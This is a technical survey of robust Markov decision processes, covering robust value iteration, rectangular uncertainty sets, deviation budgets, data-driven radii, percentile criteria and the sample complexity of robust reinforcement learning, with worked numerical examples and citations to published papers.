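v(s) = max over π(s) of { min over P(s) in U(s) of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′) ] }

Here π(s) is the list of action probabilities in state s, U(s) is the set of possible transitions out of s, and r(s,a,s′) is the reward for moving to s′ after action a. If the set is state-action-rectangular, the adversary can minimise separately for each action. Randomising then gains nothing, and the equation becomes simpler:

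v(s) = max over a of { min over P(s,a) in U(s,a) of Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′) ] }

The right-hand side is an operator T that turns one list of state values into another. Suppose two lists v and w differ by at most d in every state. For fixed action probabilities and fixed transitions, the two right-hand sides differ by at most γd, because the probabilities add up to 1 and γ multiplies the values. Taking the minimum over the same transitions and the maximum over the same action probabilities cannot widen this gap, so T(v) and T(w) also differ by at most γd. This property makes T a contraction. It leaves exactly one list v* unchanged, and applying it repeatedly to any other list converges to v*.

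Robust value iteration uses this property:

1. Start with any list of values, such as all zeros.
2. In each state, solve the max-min problem on the right-hand side with the current values. The results form the next list.
3. Stop when no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ). Every value is then within ε of v*.
4. In each state, use the action probabilities that attain the maximum.

After t rounds, the error is at most γᵗ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, 66 rounds are enough to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000, the same number as without robustness. The policy from the last step has a guarantee within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible guarantee, or 18ε here.

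Other standard methods carry over less well to robust MDPs. The same bound on the number of rounds holds for policy iteration, but each round requires solving the adversary's whole MDP. Linear programming works for ordinary MDPs because their Bellman operator is convex, whereas the robust operator combines a maximum with a minimum and is generally neither convex nor concave. Grand-Clément gives a linear program for some state-action-rectangular sets, but it needs a block of variables for each deterministic policy, which means more than a million blocks for 10 states and 4 actions.

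The contraction proof doesn't use rectangularity, so value iteration also converges for a set that is not rectangular, but the result may not be the robust value. In the example with states A and B, value iteration gives 0 for both states, although the designer can guarantee 0.25 from a random start. The result is still a valid lower bound, because T in effect replaces the set with the smallest state-rectangular set that contains it.

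### Solving the inner problem

The extra work in each round is the adversary's minimisation. For a given state and action, let z(s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′) be the value of landing in s′. The adversary picks the distribution near the nominal one with the lowest average z. Suppose three next states are possible, with z equal to 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal average is 6.8.

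The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary does the most damage by moving 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and an average of 5.8. With a radius of 0.6, it moves all 0.5 from the best state and then 0.1 from the middle one, which gives probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.8 and an average of 1.2. This calculation is easy once the next states are sorted by value.

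If the state with the highest z has probability at least δ, a radius of δ lowers the average by δ times the difference between the highest and lowest z. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023) derive the same penalty in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* for sets defined by the L1 norm, which is twice the total variation distance. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the robust Bellman equation is the ordinary one minus a penalty of γδ × (max v − min v).

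Under this formula, the nominal policy is already the robust one if δ is the same for every state-action pair, every pair leads to the best state with a probability of at least δ, and the adversary may move probability to the worst state from anywhere. The penalty then lowers every state's value equally, so it doesn't change which action is best. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee is lower than the nominal value by 0.9 times the difference in value between the best and worst states. Robust planning can change decisions when δ varies between actions, or when the adversary can do less damage after some actions than others. Kumar and colleagues also consider sets that keep impossible transitions impossible, in which the damage depends on the states that each action can reach.

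KL sets use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(s′) ln[p(s′)/p₀(s′)], to measure how far a distribution p is from the nominal p₀. To solve the inner problem, charge the adversary a price λ for each unit of divergence. Its best response is to multiply each nominal probability by e^(−z(s′)/λ) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Substituting this response gives the dual formula:

min over p with KL(p‖p₀) ≤ δ of Σ p(s′)z(s′) = sup over λ > 0 of { −λ ln Σ p₀(s′)e^(−z(s′)/λ) − λδ }

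The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over the single number λ. In the three-state example, a radius of 0.085 corresponds to λ = 10, and the worst distribution is about 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36, with an average of 5.15.

The choice of distance also determines which failures the set can include. The KL adversary can only rescale nominal probabilities, so a KL set offers no protection against transitions that have probability zero in the nominal model. A total variation set includes such transitions unless the designer excludes them.

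The inner problem need not make planning much slower. Kumar and colleagues show that robust value iteration has the same time complexity as the ordinary version for sets defined by the L1 or L2 norm. Other Lp norms add logarithmic factors because they require a binary search.

### Duality, stationary policies and the timing of the adversary's choice

The main theorems assume that the uncertainty set is compact, which means closed and bounded. Some also assume that it is convex.

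| Shape of the set | Best policy against a static adversary | Does the order of moves matter? | Are the best static and dynamic guarantees equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action-rectangular, convex or not | Stationary and deterministic | No | Yes |
| State-rectangular and convex | Stationary, may need to randomise | No | Yes |
| State-rectangular, not convex | May need memory | It can | Not always |
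| Not rectangular | May need memory | It can | Not always |

The order of moves does not matter if strong duality holds:

max over π of [ min over P of R(π, P) ] = min over P of [ max over π of R(π, P) ]

Both sides use stationary policies. On the left the designer moves first, and on the right the adversary does. General minimax theorems do not apply directly, because the return is neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel. However, the one-step expression in the robust Bellman equation is linear in each of them separately, so a minimax theorem applies in each state. Because the set is rectangular, the worst transitions from all states together form a kernel in the set.

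Strong duality also explains why memory stops helping:

1. A designer who has to choose a policy before the adversary picks a kernel can guarantee no more than one who chooses afterwards.
2. A designer who chooses afterwards faces an ordinary MDP, for which a stationary policy is optimal.
3. By strong duality, a designer restricted to stationary policies can guarantee the same amount when moving first.

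The two-kernel set fails because it is not convex. Including every p between 0 and 1 makes it convex, and the best guarantee falls from 4.29 to the stationary value of 2.37.

State-action-rectangular sets do not have to be convex, because the adversary can pick the worst transitions for every action at once. It therefore gains no advantage from moving second and seeing which action the designer prefers.

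The last column of the table concerns when the adversary chooses. Against a dynamic adversary that sees the current state before choosing, a stationary policy is optimal for any compact state-rectangular set, convex or not. The adversary can choose again at each step, so what the designer learns about one step need not hold at the next. The optimal guarantee is the same as the best a stationary policy can achieve against a static adversary. The optimal values against the two adversaries can therefore differ only if memory helps against the static one, and it does not help when the set is convex.

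This equality applies to the best guarantees, not to every policy. When the set contains every p from 0 to 1, the policy that learns from its first round guarantees 2.37 against a static adversary but only 0.45 against a dynamic one. A designer who expects the environment to drift should therefore use the stationary solution, even though a learning policy may have the same static guarantee.

Without rectangularity, static and dynamic adversaries can force very different returns even when the designer has no decisions to make. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and gives a reward of 1 whenever the process stays where it is. Each kernel in the set has a single probability λ of moving to state one, whichever state the process is in. A dynamic adversary can alternate between λ = 0 and λ = 1 so that the process changes state at every step, which makes the return zero. A static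 adversary must keep one λ, and at γ = 0.9 it cannot push the return below 4.99.

If a dynamic adversary sees the current state before choosing an environment, a designer planning against it gains nothing by modelling how errors in different states are related. The adversary uses only the transitions out of the current state, so it can do whatever the smallest state-rectangular set containing the original set would allow.

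### Stochastic games and randomised policies

Robust MDPs closely resemble stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, two players act in each state, and their actions together determine the payoff and the next state. In a robust MDP, the second player is an adversary that chooses the transitions. Satia and Lave noted the similarity in 1973.

A state-action-rectangular set behaves like a game in which the adversary replies after seeing the designer's action, so randomising doesn't help the designer. A state-rectangular set behaves like a game in which both players move at the same time. Randomising can help there because a predictable player can do badly, as in rock-paper-scissors.

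Grand-Clément gives a small example with γ = 0.5. From the first state, action one leads to the second state with probability p, and action two leads there with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown and can be anything from 0 to 1. Otherwise the process stays in the first state. The second state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and reaching it through action two adds a bonus of 1.

A policy that always uses the same action guarantees nothing, because the adversary can set p = 0 against action one, so that the process never leaves the first state, or p = 1 against action two. Choosing action one with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, guarantees 0.85. If the adversary moves first, its best choice of p is also about 0.73, which limits the designer to the same 0.85, as strong duality requires.

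At that p, both actions are equally good, so a designer who solved the ordinary MDP for the worst kernel could choose either action alone and would have a guarantee of zero. Knowing the worst kernel is therefore not enough to find the robust policy. The example also shows that the exact solution can involve irrational numbers even when every input is rational, which is why algorithms compute approximations.

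Kumar and colleagues describe the optimal mixture explicitly for sets in which the adversary has one budget per state to spread over the actions. Suppose three actions are nominally worth 10, 9 and 4, and spending the whole budget on one action lowers its worth by 3. Under an L1 budget, always taking the best action guarantees 7. Splitting evenly between the best two guarantees 8, because their average is 9.5 and an attack on either one takes effect only half the time, which lowers the average by 1.5. Adding the third action lowers the guarantee to 6.67. The best policy for an L1 budget always splits evenly between the top few actions. For an L2 budget, it chooses each action in proportion to how far its nominal worth exceeds the state's robust value, and ignores actions that fall below that value.

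Grand-Clément proves that if the transitions in a state can vary in k independent ways, the designer never needs to mix more than k + 1 actions there. One unknown parameter therefore requires at most two actions. He also notes that randomised policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments. This is a practical argument for state-action-rectangular sets, which never require randomising.

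### Why dynamic programming needs rectangularity

Rectangularity is sufficient for dynamic programming to give correct robust values. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is also necessary if the values must be correct whatever the rewards.

Their proof relies on a condition called simultaneous solvability. The Bellman equation minimises separately in each state, but a static adversary must achieve all the minima with a single kernel. In the example with states A and B, the minimum in A requires p = 1 and the minimum in B requires p = 0, so no kernel achieves both. If, for every possible list of rewards and values, some kernel in the set achieves all the minima at once, then the set must be rectangular once all mixtures of its members are added. The mixtures have to be included because they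 never change the minimum of a linear function.

Grand-Clément also shows that, in problems with at least two states and two actions, state-rectangular sets are the only convex sets for which, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, a single policy is optimal from every starting distribution.

Both results depend on the condition "whatever the rewards". Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study sets in which every row of the kernel mixes a few unknown distributions, called factors, in fixed proportions. A factor might describe how patients' health tends to change. The adversary picks each factor independently, but transitions out of different states are still linked because they can share factors. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that if rewards do not depend on the next state, strong duality holds, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, and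 a form of value iteration finds it.

The two-state example with the alternating adversary has a set of this kind with a single factor, since both states share the same distribution over next states. The example gives a reward for staying in the same state, so the adversary's best choice is to send the process from each state to the other, which requires a different distribution for each state. If the rewards depended only on the current state, the best choice from both states would be to send the process to the less valuable one, and a single factor would be enough.

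Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, whenever dynamic programming works for a factor set, some rectangular set gives every stationary policy the same robust value. Modelling the factors may help a designer describe what is uncertain, but the rectangular set gives the same assessment of these policies. Approximation methods and algorithms for particular structures remain available for other sets, but without the general guarantees of dynamic programming.

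### The uncertainty set as an input

These theorems establish which policy is best for a given set of environments, but not how to choose the set or its radius, or whether the set contains the real environment. If it does not, robust value iteration converges just as fast, but the policy's actual return may fall below the computed lower bound.

The theorems are also no evidence that errors in different states are independent. Designers often assume rectangularity because it makes the computation feasible. Goyal and Grand-Clement point out that in many applications the transition probabilities depend on common underlying factors, so errors in different states would tend to occur together. A designer can enclose a set with linked errors in the smallest rectangular set that contains it, which keeps the floor valid but adds caution.

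## How the shape and size of the set make policies too cautious

When model errors are linked across states, a rectangular set that contains them still gives a valid lower bound on a policy's return, but the bound may be so low that the designer rejects policies that would do well. This happens partly because a rectangular set allows the worst error in every state at once, and partly because a radius chosen from data is often larger than a guarantee on the return requires.

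### Ten steps that can all go wrong

For example, a task might have ten steps that must all succeed, each with a failure probability of 0.10 under the nominal model and at most 0.15 in the uncertainty set. The nominal chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. If the set is rectangular, the adversary raises all ten failure probabilities to 0.15 and the chance drops to 0.85¹⁰, or 0.197. If it can raise only two of them, the chance is 0.9⁸ × 0.85², or 0.311.

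This difference can change which plan a designer chooses. If a second plan finishes with a known probability of 0.25, the designer would prefer it under the rectangular set but would prefer the ten-step task if at most two steps can deviate.

Whether 0.197 is too pessimistic depends on why the nominal figure might be wrong. It is too pessimistic if each step relies on a different part with its own small chance of being faulty, because ten faults at once are extremely unlikely. But if all ten steps rely on the same worn motor, their failure probabilities rise together and 0.197 is the right number to plan for.

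### A budget for deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, address separate faults. They keep a range of possible parameters for each state but allow at most D deviations from the nominal model. With D = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP, and with a large enough D it is a rectangular robust MDP.

They also give a rule for choosing D. Suppose that deviations occur independently and that m of them are expected. With probability at least 1 − δ, their number is then no higher than

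m + (L/3) × [1 + √(1 + 18m/L)], where L = ln(1/δ)

If each of the ten steps has a 5% chance of deviating, m is 0.5. For 95% confidence the formula gives 3.5, so a budget of three is enough. The formula is slightly conservative, since a budget of two would be enough 98.8% of the time under the binomial distribution. For 100 steps the formula gives 11.6, so the budget falls from 30% of the steps to 11%.

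The problem's computational difficulty depends on when the adversary uses its budget of deviations. If it must choose the deviating states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's parameters can vary only along a line segment. The exception is when only the rewards are uncertain, in which case a designer can find the best policy in polynomial time.

In the adaptive version, the adversary decides at each step, after seeing the action, whether to use up one deviation. The decision maker then learns whether it did. Mannor and colleagues solve this version by working backwards in time, with the remaining budget d as part of the state:

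v(s, d) = max over a of the smaller of
- the nominal reward plus the average of v(s′, d) under the nominal transitions
- the lowest value, over the parameters allowed in s, of the reward plus the average of v(s′, d − 1)

When d = 0, only the nominal line applies. The state space grows by a factor of D + 1, which is manageable for small budgets. Mannor and colleagues extend the method to infinite horizons and to small deviations that each use a fraction of a unit.

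The method requires the decision maker to recognise deviations. Mannor and colleagues give the examples of a storm on a helicopter's route and a market crash, which are hard to miss. Grand-Clément points out that this requirement differs greatly from the usual robust MDP, in which the decision maker sees only states and actions. In the ten-step task, the decision maker could not tell from a single success whether the failure probability had been 0.10 or 0.15, and so could not follow a policy that depends on the remaining budget.

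Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive version on a simulated shop that holds up to 20 items and orders stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day. On a "rush" day 20 arrive at once. Demand that high would occur by chance on about one normal day in 300, so rushes are easy to recognise. With a budget close to the expected number of rushes, the adaptive policy did about as well as one designed with knowledge of the rush probability. The nominal policy and the policy that prepared for a rush every day both did worse. The test was favourable because the simulated rushes were independent, as the theory assumes, and because the budget was close to the expected number of rushes. A designer who doesn't know how often rushes occur can't set the budget so well.

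### Sets in which the past limits the adversary

A budget is one case of a broader class that the same three researchers introduced in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016). The adversary's earlier choices may restrict what it can still do in states the process has not yet visited. The set is k-rectangular if, for every group of unvisited states, those choices can leave at most k different collections of possible transitions.

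A state-rectangular set has k = 1, because the past never restricts the adversary. A budget of D deviations has k = D + 1, because only the number of deviations remaining matters. To solve such a problem, the designer labels each state with the collection that is still possible. This multiplies the number of states by at most k, and dynamic programming works on the enlarged problem.

Unions and intersections of k-rectangular sets are also k-rectangular, but k can grow quickly. Suppose the set is a union of ten models, each with its own rectangular range. The adversary's past choices could leave any nonempty combination of the ten possible, so there are up to 1,023 combinations. The decision maker must also observe the transition probabilities the adversary used, not just the resulting states. Grand-Clément adds that the definition relies on a finite horizon in which the process visits each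 state at most once, and that it is unclear how to extend it to infinite horizons.

### Sets built from common factors

The factor sets of Goyal and Grand-Clement suit the opposite situation, in which one cause affects many states. A set is r-rectangular if every transition distribution in it has the form

P(·|s,a) = u₁(s,a)w₁ + … + uᵣ(s,a)wᵣ

Here the weights u are the known mixing proportions, and w₁ to wᵣ are the uncertain factors, which the adversary picks independently.

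In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that the robust policy for a factor set had a better worst case than the nominal policy. It also had a higher nominal reward and better empirical performance than the robust policy for a state-rectangular set. They concluded that factor sets are less conservative.

This conclusion is doubtful because Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that the smallest rectangular set containing a factor set has the same robust values as the factor set when rewards do not depend on the next state. The version of a factor that hurts the designer most after one state also hurts most after every other state, so the adversary would gain nothing by choosing a different version for each state. The worn motor has the same effect in the ten-step task, where the floor is still 0.197 when the steps are linked.

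Linking the states therefore can't itself explain the gains in the experiments. Presumably the rectangular set in the comparison was wider than the smallest one containing the factor set. A designer could have got the same worst-case guarantee from a tighter rectangular set, although thinking in terms of factors may be a good way to find that set.

If rewards do depend on the next state, linking can make a real difference, but Grand-Clément shows that computing the worst case of a fixed policy is then NP-hard, even with a single factor. The best policy may also need memory. In his two-state example with γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33, while a policy that uses an early observation to estimate the factor guarantees −2.66.

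### Choosing the radius from data

Designers often use a statistical confidence region as the uncertainty set, as Wiesemann and colleagues do. If the region contains the true kernel with probability 1 − δ, a policy's worst-case expected return over the region is a lower bound on its true expected return with at least that probability.

Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, examine the most common construction, which makes no assumptions about the true probabilities. For a state-action pair with n observed transitions, it allows every distribution within an L1 distance of

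√[ (2/n) × ln(SA × 2^S / δ) ]

from the observed frequencies, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The factor SA is there because the regions for all pairs have to be right at the same time. The factor 2^S covers errors in the estimated probability of every possible group of next states.

With 10 states, 4 actions, 100 observations per state-action pair and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.52, so the adversary can move up to 26% of the probability in every transition. With 100 states, the radius rises to 1.25 and the adversary can move up to 63%. Bringing the radius back to 0.52 would take about 575 observations for each of the 400 pairs.

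An uncertainty set may include transitions that cannot happen. In *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang and Hong (2023) give the example of a gust of wind, which may push a drone to a nearby position but not to an arbitrary one. They start from a set in which the adversary can redirect a fraction R of the probability to any state, then allow only states that the nominal model can reach from the current one in a single step. Suppose R is 0.1 and the next state is worth 9 on average. The unrestricted adversary lowers this average to 8.1 if the worst state anywhere is worth 0, while the restricted one lowers it only to 8.9 if the worst reachable state is worth 8.

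This restriction is only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of which transitions are impossible. Inferring impossibility from data is riskier, because a transition with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 observations.

### Why the floor needs less than the whole model

Petrik and Russel show that the true distribution does not have to be in the set at all. Let v be the robust value function of the chosen policy. The floor is valid if, in every state, the following holds for the policy's action:

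min over p in the set of Σ p(s′)v(s′) ≤ Σ p*(s′)v(s′)

Here p* is the true distribution. The set only has to contain some distribution that is at least as bad as p* for this particular v. A confidence region satisfies this condition for every possible value function, and therefore for every policy, which is much more than necessary.

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how much can be lost through this extra protection. A single action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The designer's beliefs about the three probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, with means of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. The aim is to find a floor on the expected reward that holds with 80% probability.

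The return depends only on q, the probability of the bad state, and equals 0.25 − 1.25q. Under these beliefs, q is below 0.077 with 80% probability, so the exact 80% floor on the return is 0.153. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) instead builds a standard 80% region for all three probabilities, with an L1 radius of 0.277. The worst distribution in that region has q = 0.18 and a return of only 0.025.

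Most of this radius comes from uncertainty about how the probability is split between the two good states, although that split doesn't affect the return. The region has to be wide enough to cover this uncertainty, and that width also lets the adversary make the bad state more likely. Under the designer's beliefs, q has less than a 2% chance of exceeding 0.18.

The rectangular shape adds to the excess caution over several steps. Suppose the limit of 0.15 in the ten-step task comes from data, with 99.5% confidence at each step so that all ten limits hold together with 95% confidence. The floor on the chance of finishing is still 0.197. But if the ten estimation errors are independent and roughly normal, they partly cancel, and the chance of finishing is above 0.31 with 95% probability. Even if all ten steps shared one error, the 95% floor would be 0.24.

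### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, start from the return instead of the model. Their percentile criterion looks for the policy π and the highest number y for which

Prob[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ

In the Bayesian form, the probability is over kernels P, weighted by how plausible they are given the data and a prior. With δ = 0.05, the designer looks for the policy with the highest return that it has a 95% probability of reaching or exceeding. As δ approaches 0, the criterion becomes the worst case over every kernel with positive probability, and at δ = 0.5 it ranks policies by their median return. In an earlier conference paper, Delage and Mannor presented the criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain MDP.

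Delage and Mannor also showed that optimising the criterion is NP-hard. Robust MDPs are a tractable substitute, since any uncertainty set with enough coverage gives a lower bound on the best y. Making policies less cautious then means raising this bound without lowering the stated confidence.

The "95%" means different things in frequentist and Bayesian guarantees. With a frequentist guarantee, the method gives a valid floor for 95% of the datasets that the true kernel could produce. With a Bayesian guarantee, the dataset is fixed, and the floor is valid for kernels to which the designer assigns a total probability of 95%. The Bayesian version can work with much less data if the prior is informative, but a poor prior makes its floor unreliable.

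### Fitting the set to the value function

The simplest Bayesian set is a credible region. The designer draws many kernels from the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data, and measures how far each one is from the average. The radius for each state-action pair is the distance within which all but a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws fall.

Petrik and Russel go further and build the set around the value functions that matter. This is circular, because the robust value function depends on the set, so their method alternates between the two:

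1. Start a list with one value function v.
2. For each state-action pair, compute the average of v under every sampled distribution. Find the cutoff that all but a fraction δ/(SA) of these averages reach.
3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains, for each value function on the list, a distribution whose average is at or below the cutoff.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets. If they also meet the condition for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

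The procedure may never stop, in which case the designer can fall back on credible regions for the pairs that still fail.

Petrik and Russel first tested the sets on a single transition to five states worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated datasets of each size and a target of 95% confidence. The floors from standard confidence regions and credible regions never exceeded the true value, although the target allowed them to in 5% of cases. The value-based sets gave higher floors, which exceeded the true value in about 5% of cases, as intended.

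They then used two complete MDPs, a standard six-state benchmark called RiverSwim and a model of a growing animal population. The value-based sets again gave the tightest floors, but none of the robust methods produced an invalid one, so even the value-based sets were more cautious than the target required. One likely reason is that δ must be divided among all state-action pairs. For RiverSwim's 12 pairs, an overall 5% leaves about 0.4% each, and the rectangular set then assumes all the pairs are at their pessimistic limits at once.

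Behzadian and colleagues keep the coverage requirement but change the shape of each region. They prove that the robust floor falls short of the best percentile guarantee by at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest span of any region. A region's span is the difference between the highest and lowest average values that its distributions can give. A large region can have a small span if it is wide only in directions that hardly affect the value. Their algorithm therefore measures distance with larger weights for states whose values are far from the middle, then recomputes the radius so that the region still has the required coverage.

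The table gives their results for L1 regions at 95% confidence. Each number is the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return under the average model, divided by that best return, so smaller is better.

| Problem | Bayesian, equal weights | Bayesian, optimised | Frequentist, equal weights | Frequentist, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
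| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The optimised weights cut the gap by an average factor (geometric mean) of 2.8 in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 in the frequentist one, but the results varied widely between problems. In the Bayesian setting, the gap fell by more than a factor of six for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, but hardly changed for the inventory problem. In the frequentist setting, it barely shrank for three of the five problems. The population model's guarantee remained far below its nominal return with every method, so it would be of little use to a manager. These figures compare guarantees and don't show how much better the policies would perform in practice.

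The frequentist theorem requires the designer to choose the weights and the radius from separate data, so it does not cover the experiments, which used the same data for both.

Lobo and colleagues do without an explicit set. In each state, they replace the adversary's minimum with a low percentile of the next step's value across the posterior samples:

v(s) = max over a of the α-percentile of Σ p(s′)[ r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′) ]

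This operator is a contraction, so value iteration converges. Lobo and colleagues prove that it gives a tighter lower bound on the percentile criterion than credible regions do, and the advantage grows with the number of states. With plenty of data the posterior is close to normal, and an elliptical 80% region has a radius of about 3.5 standard deviations for 10 possible next states and 10.5 for 100. An 80% bound in a single direction is 0.84 standard deviations from the mean in both cases. The operator still takes a pessimistic percentile separately in each state, so it reduces the caution caused by the set's size but still assumes that all states go wrong together.

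Floors computed from samples also have errors. For the three-state example, Behzadian and colleagues report a guarantee of 0.16 with optimised weights, and Lobo and colleagues report a percentile return of 0.17, both slightly above the exact figure of 0.153. A floor of 0.17 holds with about 73% probability rather than 80%.

### What a smaller set gives up

The deviation budget and Hwang and Hong's restriction on transitions both trade safety for performance. They raise the guaranteed minimum by removing bad environments from the set, and the guarantee no longer holds if one of those environments turns out to be real. If a worn motor raises all ten failure probabilities to 0.15, the chance of finishing is 0.197, regardless of the minimum calculated with a budget of two. These methods avoid this trade-off only when the designer has independent grounds for ruling out the excluded environments,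 such as knowing that the parts fail separately.

The reply is weaker against methods that fit the set to the value function. These give the same guarantee on the chosen policy's return, at the same stated confidence, and give up only coverage of the whole model. A designer who keeps a full confidence region can compute a valid lower bound on the return of any other policy, or under new rewards, without constructing a new set. The bound from a value-based set holds only for the policy the method returns, and any change means repeating the calculation. Optimising the weights avoids this loss, because the reshaped region still covers the whole model. Switching from a frequentist to a Bayesian region does change the guarantee, which then depends on the prior.

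Smaller regions do give up some real protection, however. The wider regions in Petrik and Russel's tests were right every time, although their guarantee was only 95%, and this extra margin can absorb errors that the statistics leave out, such as a change in the environment after data collection. In the three-state example, suppose the probability of the bad state later rises to 0.15. The return falls to 0.0625, which is still above the standard region's floor of 0.025 but well below the exact 80% floor of 0.153.

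## How much data a robust policy needs

The radii in the last section came from data, so more observations justified a smaller set. Most sampling theory instead assumes a radius fixed in advance, to protect against a deployment environment that differs from the training environment. The learner then only has to estimate the nominal model at the centre of the set. Samples from that model are enough, because the centre and the radius determine the rest of the set. More data brings the policy's robust value closer to the best possible but doesn't make the set smaller.

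The sample complexity is the number of samples a learner needs to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible from every starting state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 no return exceeds 100. The sample complexity depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, its radius σ, and whether the learner can request samples, must use existing data, or must collect its own by acting.

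### Samples on request

A generative model gives the learner the most freedom, since the learner can sample a next state for any state and action. The standard method draws the same number of samples for each of the S × A state-action pairs. It uses the observed frequencies as the nominal model, places the uncertainty set around that model and runs robust value iteration.

For an ordinary MDP, the number of samples required is proportional to

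SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Some algorithms succeed with this many samples, and no algorithm can succeed on every problem with substantially fewer. For robust MDPs, the known upper and lower bounds were for years too far apart to show whether robustness made learning harder or easier.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap for total variation sets. The required number is

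SA / ((1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} ε²)

If the radius σ is at most 1−γ, the robust problem needs samples at the same rate as the ordinary one. With a larger radius, it needs fewer. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as many. For an error of ε = 1, the formulas give 100,000 samples per state-action pair for the robust problem and a million for the ordinary one.

These rates leave out constants and describe the hardest problem of a given size, so they are more useful for comparing types of problem than for deciding how much data to collect for a particular one. A real warehouse may need far less data than the formula gives. The rates also assume a finite table of states and actions, with no neural network generalising between them.

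### Why a strong adversary makes learning cheaper

The saving comes from the spread of the robust values, meaning the difference D between the best and the worst state. A total variation adversary can always divert a fraction σ of the probability to the worst state, which limits D:

1. The worst-case average value of the next state is at most (1−σ) max v + σ min v.
2. A single step earns at most 1, so max v ≤ 1 + γ[(1−σ) max v + σ min v].
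3. Subtracting min v from both sides, and using the fact that values are never negative, gives D ≤ 1 + γ(1−σ)D. The spread is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ(1−σ)).

At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, robust values can differ by at most 9.2, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary MDP. The limit is lower because the adversary has a 10% chance at every step of ending the advantage of a good state.

The learner estimates the average value of the next state from samples, and this estimate is less noisy when the possible values are close together. In the analysis by Shi and colleagues, the number of samples needed per state-action pair is proportional to the spread of these values times the square of the effective horizon, divided by ε². With an effective horizon of 100, the numerator is 100 × 100² for the ordinary problem and roughly 10 × 100² for the robust one.

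Needing fewer samples doesn't make the resulting policy better. The robust problem scores policies differently from the standard one, giving little weight to distant consequences. With σ = 0.1, a plan that yields its reward only after 50 uninterrupted steps has a 0.5% chance of being completed against an adversary that keeps diverting the process. A robust learner doesn't need a precise estimate of such a plan's value because it will hardly ever choose the plan. If the deployment environment is the nominal one, the designer loses the reward the plan would have produced.

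At σ = 1 the adversary can send the process to the worst state after every action, so the best robust policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the rewards are known, finding this policy requires no samples, but only because it does not depend on the transition probabilities.

Using the same ε for both problems also makes the robust one look easier than it is, because an error of 1 is about 1% of the possible spread in the ordinary problem and about 10% in the robust one. If the designer instead accepts an error of 10% of the spread in both, the formulas give 10,000 samples per pair for the ordinary problem and 100,000 for the robust one, ten times as many.

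### Sets that magnify rare events

Chi-squared sets limit the sum of (p − p₀)²/p₀ over the possible next states, where p₀ is the nominal probability and p the adversary's. For these sets, Shi and colleagues prove that SA(1+σ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples are enough. At a radius σ of about 1, no method can do substantially better, so the problem requires more samples than standard reinforcement learning by a factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

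A chi-squared adversary can multiply the probability of a rare event. If an outcome has nominal probability p, the adversary can raise it to p + √(σp(1−p)). With σ = 1, a probability of 1 in 10,000 rises to about 1 in 100. The outcome then matters a great deal in the worst case, but 1,000 samples have a 90% chance of missing it. A total variation adversary with a radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the probability whether the outcome was rare or impossible, so missing it in the samples makes little difference.

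The same radius allows different amounts of change under different distances. A chi-squared radius of 1 allows a fair coin to land tails every time, while a total variation radius of 0.1 allows tails at most 60% of the time. The chi-squared radius that allows the same 60% is 0.04. At these matched radii, ignoring constants, the lower bound of Shi and colleagues is about three times the ordinary rate for chi-squared and a tenth of the ordinary rate for total variation. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the shape of the set as well as its size.

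For other chi-squared radii, the amount of data needed is less certain. At σ = 10 and γ = 0.99, the lower bound is about 7% of the ordinary rate and the upper bound is 1,100 times that rate.

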